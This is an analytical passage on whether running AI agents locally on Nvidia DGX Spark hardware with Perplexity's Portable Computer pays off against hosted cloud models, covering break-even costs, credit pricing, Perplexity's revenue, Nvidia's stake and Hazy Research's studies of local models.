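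These percentages depend on the kind of task. Longer tasks favor the local machine because a host charges for repeated text every time the model rereads it, while a local server can reuse its stored work with little extra computation. Doubling the example to forty steps and 60,000 written tokens raises the hosted price to about 25 cents. The machine running at 12 tokens a second still doesn't pay for itself, since it could finish only 17 such tasks a day, which would cost a little over $4 at the hosted price.

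Harder tasks can change the result. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B (Xhigh) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives the cost of running the model on a set of demanding test tasks at its highest reasoning setting. On DeepInfra, each task costs 93 cents and takes 45 minutes. At the 46 tokens a second that OpenRouter shows for DeepInfra, the model would write roughly 125,000 tokens in that time. At 12 tokens a second, a DGX Spark would need almost three hours for each task and would have to write for about 22 hours a day to break even. At 48 tokens a second, it would have to write for only about five hours a day. But Multiverse Computing, a cheaper host, runs the same tasks for 34 cents each, which raises the break-even point at 48 tokens a second to almost 15 hours a day.

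*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) applies the same basic method to larger installations. It defines break-even as the point when total spending on local computing equals what a cloud service would have charged. Its capacity figures work out to 176 hours a month, or eight hours on each of 22 working days. A DGX Spark running for those hours at 48 tokens a second would complete about 980 example tasks a month, which would cost $93 at hosted prices. With running costs of $10 a month, the 128 GB version would pay for itself in seven years, or in 42 years at 12 tokens a second.

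One person's agent will seldom be that busy. *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, by the American insurer GEICO, uses Little's law from queueing theory to explain the problem: the average number of requests in progress equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one takes. Someone who runs four 42-minute tasks a day has, on average, 0.12 tasks in progress, so the machine is idle 88% of the time. GEICO compares owning hardware to renting a car, which makes sense for a long trip but not for one visit to the shops. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) prices a much bigger machine, a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, at $1.013 million over five years and warns that a cloud service may still be cheaper if the work comes in bursts.

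For the Pro subscriber who spends $200 a month, the $120 of credits moved to the machine would buy about 53 runs like DataCamp's. If each run is about the size of the example task, a host would charge $5 a month for all of them, less than the $6 of electricity that an idle DGX Spark uses. Renting the model would save $115 a month from the start, while running it on the machine would save $110 a month after an outlay of $6,995. DataCamp did not report how many tokens its run used, but even if it used five times as many as the example task, the hosted bill would only be about $25.

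Renting has drawbacks. The user has to set up another harness, such as Pi or Hermes, and the files leave the machine. DeepInfra advertises "zero retention", presumably meaning that it keeps no copy of a customer's text, but this is a promise rather than a technical barrier. Speeds on OpenRouter ranged from 16 to 902 tokens a second across hosts, and one host was available only 82% of the time. In return, the user may get a more accurate copy of the model, because DeepInfra uses eight bits per parameter while Perplexity compresses its download much more.

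### How the sum goes wrong

The most common mistake is probably counting unused credits as money saved. If a Max subscriber's work already fit within the allowance, *B* is zero, and the machine costs $10 a month more than it saves until the plan changes.

Correction time can reduce the savings even more. The Pro subscriber's 53 local runs save $110 a month after running costs, or about $2.07 each. At $40 an hour, two extra minutes of editing per run cost $71 a month. The net saving falls to $39, and the payback period for the 128 GB machine rises from just over five years to almost fifteen. A little more than three extra minutes per run would eliminate the saving. The formula should subtract the value of this time along with the running cost.

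Today's prices may also not last for three years. On 15 August, the day after Qwen 3.8 27B came out, OpenRouter listed only one host for it, which charged $0.45 per million tokens read and $3.20 per million written. At those rates, the example task cost 31 cents without any discount for repeated text. By late November, it cost 13 cents at DeepInfra's promotional rate, also without that discount.

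Perplexity's charges may not follow those prices down, but even a modest fall would keep the machine from paying for itself. Suppose the work that the Pro subscriber moved would have cost $120 in credits in the first month and 2% less each month after that. However long the machine runs, the savings could never exceed $120 / 0.02, or $6,000. The 128 GB version would never pay for itself, and after running costs neither would the 64 GB version. Prices could also rise. If credits became 50% more expensive straight after the purchase, the payback period for the 128 GB machine would fall from 64 months to 41. Perplexity warns on its help page that credit prices and task ranges may change, so a careful buyer would work out both cases.

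Free tasks are easy to overvalue. Gangwar suggests that local work could make a huge difference to people with high-volume tasks, and it could if they were already paying for those tasks. Suppose someone who used to run twenty $4 tasks a month now runs a hundred on the machine. The hundred tasks would cost $400 at Perplexity's prices, but the user saves only the $80 they used to spend. The other eighty are worth whatever the user would have paid for them, which may be very little, since the user never bought them before. If each result takes five minutes to read, the extra eighty also add almost seven hours of reading a month.

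## Who gains from moving agent work off the cloud

When a task finishes on the user's machine, Perplexity sells no credits, but it keeps the subscription revenue and doesn't pay for model computation. Nvidia earns money when it sells the machine, regardless of how much work the machine later does. The arrangement suits both companies well enough to last for some time, though Perplexity could change its terms. Studies show that small models can take over some of the cloud's work, but there is no sign yet that this is reducing total cloud use or cloud providers' revenue.

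### What Perplexity gives up

The effect on Perplexity depends on which customers move their work. Perplexity does not publish its costs, so the table uses an assumed computing cost of 60 cents for every dollar of cloud work at credit prices. The Pro and Max subscribers are those from the previous section.

| Customer | Monthly revenue | Computing costs | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro subscriber moves $120 of bought credits to the machine | −$120 | −$72 | −$48 |
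| Max subscriber moves $60 of work that the allowance covered | No change | −$36 | +$36 |
| Max subscriber moves $60 of work and switches to Pro | −$140 | −$36 | −$104 |
| New Pro subscriber runs tasks only on the machine | +$20 | Almost none | +$20 |

Perplexity does best when Max subscribers keep their plan and leave their allowance unused. It loses most when they switch to Pro, and would need about five new local-only subscribers to offset each switch. The 60-cent figure is a guess, and at 90 cents the loss on the first customer would shrink from $48 to $12 a month.

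Escalating local tasks to a cloud model brings back some of the lost credit sales. In Perplexity's coding test, occasional advice from a cloud model cost 64% as much as running the whole task in the cloud. A customer whose work needed that much help would still buy nearly two-thirds as many credits as before.

Perplexity's contracts may delay its savings on computing. According to *Perplexity*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, the company signed a three-year, $750 million deal with Microsoft in January 2026 for access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. If the deal commits Perplexity to a minimum, moving work to customers' machines saves money on those models only when its use is above that minimum. Perplexity has grown so fast since January that its use may already be above the minimum.

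### From flat subscriptions to credits

Perplexity has tightened a generous offer before. Pro once included unlimited searches for $20 a month. Asplund reports in *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* that the company cut this to 200 searches a day and 20 queries a month for Deep Research, its tool for longer reports. The limits pushed heavy users towards Max and Enterprise Max, which costs $325 per person. Sacra's profile still describes Pro queries as unlimited, so Perplexity may have changed the limits again. In February 2026 Perplexity launched Computer and began charging credits on top of subscriptions. Max subscribers can't raise their monthly limit on credit charges above $5,000, so Asplund slightly overstates the risk in saying there is no ceiling on what one user can now spend.

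Revenue grew quickly after the change. The figures below are annualised, which usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Date | Annualised revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $63 million | Sacra's estimate |
| End of 2025 | $232 million | Sacra's estimate |
| April 2026 | $500 million | Sacra's estimate |
| August 2026 | More than $750 million | Press reports |
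| November 2026 | $1 billion | Perplexity's chief executive |

The August figure comes from Outlook Business, and the November one from a news flash on Eastmoney, a Chinese financial site, titled *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026). Asplund writes that growth had slowed to less than 10% a month in the second half of 2025, then jumped by 50% in March, the first full month after Computer's launch.

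This timing suggests that Computer caused much of the growth, but it doesn't show how much came from credits. Some customers bought credits, some upgraded to Max, and some subscribed for the first time. Perplexity also gained paying customers in India, where a telecoms company had given its subscribers a free year of Pro. Sacra reports that Indian revenue from subscriptions and in-app purchases rose by about 60% as the first free years ran out in mid-2026.

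A local task costs Perplexity little or nothing, so the usual reason for metering is weak. The company might still meter local work, given how well it has done from metering, but it is more likely to reserve Portable Computer for its expensive plans. The Pro subscriber in the previous section, who saves $110 a month with a DGX Spark, would then have to pay $180 a month more for Max and would be worse off than before buying the machine.

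Free software limits how far Perplexity can change its terms. The same Qwen model runs in Pi, Hermes Agent and other open-source harnesses, so a customer who dislikes the new terms can cancel the subscription and keep using the hardware. Asplund notes that rivals have typically caught up with Perplexity's new products within 6 to 12 months. If that happens again, a typical buyer will have good alternatives long before recovering the price of the machine.

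### Nvidia's interest

A Pro subscription brings Perplexity $720 over three years. A DGX Spark cost $6,995 in October, nearly ten times as much, though part of that price goes to the makers of its memory.

Nvidia also has little to lose if work leaves the cloud, because its chips are used in private machines as well as in many data centres. Private machines may require more chips for the same work. The Pro subscriber's 53 monthly runs, at 42 minutes each, would use a DGX Spark for 37 hours, or 5% of the month. Twenty such users would buy twenty machines to do about as much work as one could do.

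Perplexity is one of several companies and projects that give people a reason to buy this hardware. In a post from its GTC conference, Nvidia wrote that AI developers and enthusiasts are buying DGX Sparks or building PCs to run agents such as OpenClaw, and acknowledged growing concern about the cost of tokens. It also introduced NemoClaw there, an open-source package that runs OpenClaw with local models on Nvidia machines. In June, Nvidia added support for Hermes Agent and new compressed copies of Qwen 3.6 35B, which ran 2.6 times as fast on a DGX Spark as the earlier copies it compared them with. Owners have some protection if Perplexity loses interest, since Nvidia has its own reasons to keep local agents working well.

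Nvidia and Perplexity may become more closely tied. In August, Nvidia was discussing an investment that would value Perplexity at more than $30 billion, according to The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Perplexity Investment at $30 Billion-Plus Valuation*. Perplexity was valued at $20 billion in its previous funding round, in September 2025. Nvidia already owned shares from earlier rounds.

The talks also covered a technology licence, but accounts of it conflict. Deutscher writes that Nvidia suggested licensing Perplexity's technology and hiring key employees. The Next Web's *Nvidia is in talks to back Perplexity at more than $30bn* instead describes a licence that would give Perplexity access to Nvidia's technology. The difference matters to anyone who plans to use Portable Computer for three years, because Perplexity might struggle to maintain the harness if Nvidia hired the engineers who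 built it, although Nvidia might then release something similar itself. A licence to use Nvidia's technology would probably change little for users.

No deal seems to have followed. The Next Web called the round unconfirmed in August and noted that earlier reports about Perplexity's valuation had taken months to settle. In October, *Perplexity Valuation 2026* (Pritchard, 2026) traced most of the valuations then circulating to the 2025 round. Sacra's profile, which includes November's revenue, still gives $20 billion as the latest valuation.

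Nvidia's commitments to buy shares in other companies passed $40 billion in 2026, The Next Web reports, and nearly all of those companies use the money to buy Nvidia chips. When Nvidia announced about $750 billion of AI-related commitments, the price of insuring its debt against default rose to a record. Lenders evidently worried that Nvidia was funding some of the demand for its own chips. An investment in Perplexity would fit this pattern and would also give Nvidia a stake in an app that encourages people to buy Nvidia desktop machines.

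### Automatic routing and asking first

In June 2026, Perplexity was reportedly planning a different way to divide work between the device and the cloud. AI Beat (2026) described a small routing model that would sort the parts of a task while the agent worked, without asking the user. It would send public web research to cloud models and keep confidential contracts on the device. The system was due for release in July as part of Computer. The Executive Brief's *Perplexity’s Aravind Srinivas pushes AI routing onto the PC* adds that Perplexity first demonstrated it on Intel chips but said it would work on chips from any maker.

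Both are minor outlets, and only AI Beat reports that the router would not ask permission. Sacra's profile confirms that Perplexity has a system for splitting work between devices and the cloud, but it doesn't mention permission. The evidence that Portable Computer asks first is much stronger. TechSpot reports that Perplexity's Nate Kupp said so at the launch press conference, and Nuñez and Deutscher describe the same rule.

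Perplexity may have built two different products rather than changed its mind between June and August. Hybrid Compute, the Mac feature it released in September, is closer to the June plan because a cloud model divides the task and sends the private portions to the Mac.

The two designs would produce different bills. The June router sorted work mainly by privacy. A comparison of competitors' published prices contains nothing private, so the router would probably have sent it to the cloud and used credits, even if the local model could have done it. Portable Computer would try the comparison locally first. With automatic routing, Perplexity's software would also decide how much of each task to charge for.

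Asking before each escalation leaves the decision to the user, but it interrupts them and stalls overnight jobs. Perplexity could avoid both problems with a setting that approves all escalations in advance. Anyone who turned it on would be wise to also set a low spending limit.

### What local models can do

Stanford's Hazy Research provides the most detailed evidence that work could move to private machines. Its May 2026 retrospective covers three of its own projects: Minions, Intelligence per Watt and OpenJarvis.

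Minions tested whether a cloud model and a small local model could share the work of answering questions about long documents. Small models did badly when they had to handle a long text and complicated instructions at once. In the version called MinionS, the cloud model therefore breaks the question into simple subtasks, the local model does these in parallel on short pieces of the text, and the cloud model combines the answers. On tests that included financial reports and scientific papers, MinionS achieved 97.9% of the accuracy of GPT-4o, a leading cloud model in 2024, at 5.7 times lower cost. A simpler version, in which the two models just chat with each other, achieved 87.9% at 30.4 times lower cost. These costs probably include only cloud charges, not the user's hardware.

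The savings are much larger than in Perplexity's coding test, where advice from the cloud cut the estimated cost by a factor of 1.6. Questions about a document are easy to split into independent parts, while each step of a coding task usually depends on the one before. MinionS also does its planning in the cloud, which it uses at the beginning and end of every question, so it resembles Hybrid Compute more than Portable Computer. Its division of labour might work very well for the sixty supplier contracts in the earlier example, but it would need credits to run.

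*Intelligence per Watt* measured how many questions local models can answer and how much power they need. The researchers ran more than a million queries through over twenty local models, on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Apple and SambaNova. The queries came from real chats and from sets of reasoning and exam questions. For 88.7% of the queries, at least one local model answered correctly. The best single model answered 71.3% correctly in 2025, up from 23.2% in 2023.

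The lower figure is more relevant to someone with one machine, because reaching 88.7% requires knowing in advance which of the twenty models will get each question right. The 71.3% figure is also hard to interpret, because the retrospective describes it in one place as the share of queries the model can handle and in another as a "win rate" against frontier models.

Neither figure is much use for estimating Portable Computer's savings. The study covered single questions with single answers, which Perplexity subscribers can already ask in Ask without using credits. Portable Computer saves credits on agent tasks, where mistakes can accumulate over many steps. Hazy Research itself finds that local models can now do nearly all chat and simple retrieval, but that cloud models are still better for coding and for agent tasks in a browser. However, the study included only models that use at most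 20 billion parameters per token, and Portable Computer's Qwen model is newer and uses 27 billion.

### Energy

The study measures efficiency as accuracy divided by average power draw. By this measure, local computing became 5.3 times as efficient in two years. Better models contributed a factor of about 3.1, and better hardware contributed a factor of about 1.7.

Energy use, however, depends on how long the work takes as well as on power. A DGX Spark that draws 160 watts for 42 minutes uses 112 watt-hours. If faster software finishes the same task in 10 minutes at the same power, it uses about 27 watt-hours. Accuracy per watt is the same, although the slower run uses about four times as much energy.

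Local chips were still less efficient than data-centre chips, by a factor of 1.4 to 7.4 on the same work. But the researchers found that sending easy queries to local models through a router cut energy, computing and cost by 60% to 80% compared with running everything in the cloud. Most of that saving came from using a small model where a large one was unnecessary. A cloud provider can do the same by sending easy queries to a small model in its own data centre, where the chips are more efficient and many customers share them. The result therefore supports using small models more strongly than it supports running them at home.

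### How many people have switched

The third Hazy Research project, OpenJarvis, is free software for running a personal agent on one's own devices. A frontier model in the cloud reads records of the agent's past work, looks for common failures, and suggests changes to the prompts, tools, settings or the local model itself. The software tests each change on tasks it has held back and rejects any that make the results worse. Afterwards the agent runs entirely on the device. If this worked well for office tasks, users would pay for cloud help occasionally instead of on every difficult task, and Perplexity would earn less from escalation. But users would have to let a cloud model read records that may contain private material.

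OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are the best-known agents that people run on their own computers, but their popularity is little evidence of demand for local models. Hazy Research points out that both attracted their users while relying on cloud models. The harness runs on the user's computer, but the model runs in a data centre and the user pays for its tokens.

Hardware sales would also be weak evidence. Someone may buy an RTX Spark laptop for games or video editing and never run an agent on it. Nvidia says enthusiasts are buying DGX Sparks for agents, but it doesn't say how many. Local work is hard to count because it produces no bill. Perplexity could report how many tasks its subscribers finish on their own machines, which would be far more informative than computer sales.

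### The case for staying in the cloud

Several factors favour the cloud. Memory has become much more expensive, private machines sit idle most of the time, and hosting companies charge about ten cents for a task that takes a DGX Spark 42 minutes. Memory prices and idle hours matter much less to someone who already owns a suitable graphics card or Mac. RTX Spark laptops could add people to this group, though a buyer who pays for extra memory to run larger models is still buying hardware for AI.

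Privacy is the strongest argument for working locally when cloud hosting is cheap, since local files never have to leave the machine, but this advantage may shrink. In a follow-up, *Secure Minions*, Hazy Research ran the cloud model in a protected area of an Nvidia H100 chip. The user's device can check that the protection is in place before it sends anything, and the cloud provider's administrators cannot read the text. A client contract that forbids uploading files would still rule this out, but someone mainly worried about the provider's employees reading their files might accept it.

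Cloud models also keep improving. Hazy Research estimates that open models trail the best cloud models by 6 to 12 months on most tasks for personal agents. How much this gap matters depends on whether users' needs grow. If a firm wants the same summary of its invoices every month, it can move that job to its own machine as soon as local models are good enough, and it won't move the job back when cloud models improve. But a firm that gives its agent harder work each year may always want the latest cloud model for much of it. Most users probably have both kinds of work, so the easy and repetitive jobs are likely to move first.

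### Tasks, total use and revenue

Nuñez called the launch "one of the most aggressive attempts yet" to move serious agent work off the cloud. Such a move could mean that some tasks shift to private machines, total cloud use falls, or cloud providers lose revenue, and each claim needs its own evidence.

Data support the claim that some tasks can move off the cloud. Minions and *Intelligence per Watt* measured what local models can do, and Perplexity's benchmarks show a small model completing office work in the company's harness. None of these tests measures how much work people have moved.

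Total cloud use may keep growing even as tasks move to local machines. Hazy Research describes local and cloud computing as complements because demand is rising faster than cloud capacity, and local machines free data centres for harder questions. However, its retrospective gives no figures for total demand, and Hazy Research wants people to adopt its own hybrid software.

Cheap local work can also increase cloud use directly. The user in the previous section who used to buy twenty $4 tasks a month, for $80, and now runs a hundred on the machine may still escalate some of the steps. If escalation averages 80 cents a task, the user spends $80 a month on credits, exactly as before. In general, cloud spending rises if

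new number of tasks / old number of tasks > cloud price per task / escalation cost per local task

In Perplexity's coding test, the cloud cost per task was 65 cents without the adviser and 41.5 cents with it, so a user who ran 60% more tasks with the adviser would spend more on the cloud than before. If escalation cost 4 cents on a task that would otherwise cost $4, the user would have to run more than a hundred times as many tasks to spend more. Perplexity has not published the typical cost of escalation for office work, so it is unclear which case is closer to normal. That cost also determines how much Perplexity gains from offering local work without credits.

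A host's revenue can fall while use rises if prices drop. The hosted price of the example task fell from 31 cents in August to 13 cents in November, so a host charging those prices needed 2.4 times as many tasks to earn the same amount. More hosts began offering the model over that period, so competition between them probably explains the price drop better than customers moving to their own machines.

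Perplexity's revenue grew by roughly 10% a month from April to August, before Portable Computer came out, and at about the same rate from August to November, so there is no sign that the product hurt revenue. But Portable Computer may have had too few users in its first three months to affect the total, and growth elsewhere could easily hide a loss of credit sales. Perplexity could run a better test with its billing records by comparing what the same customers spent on credits before and after they began working locally.
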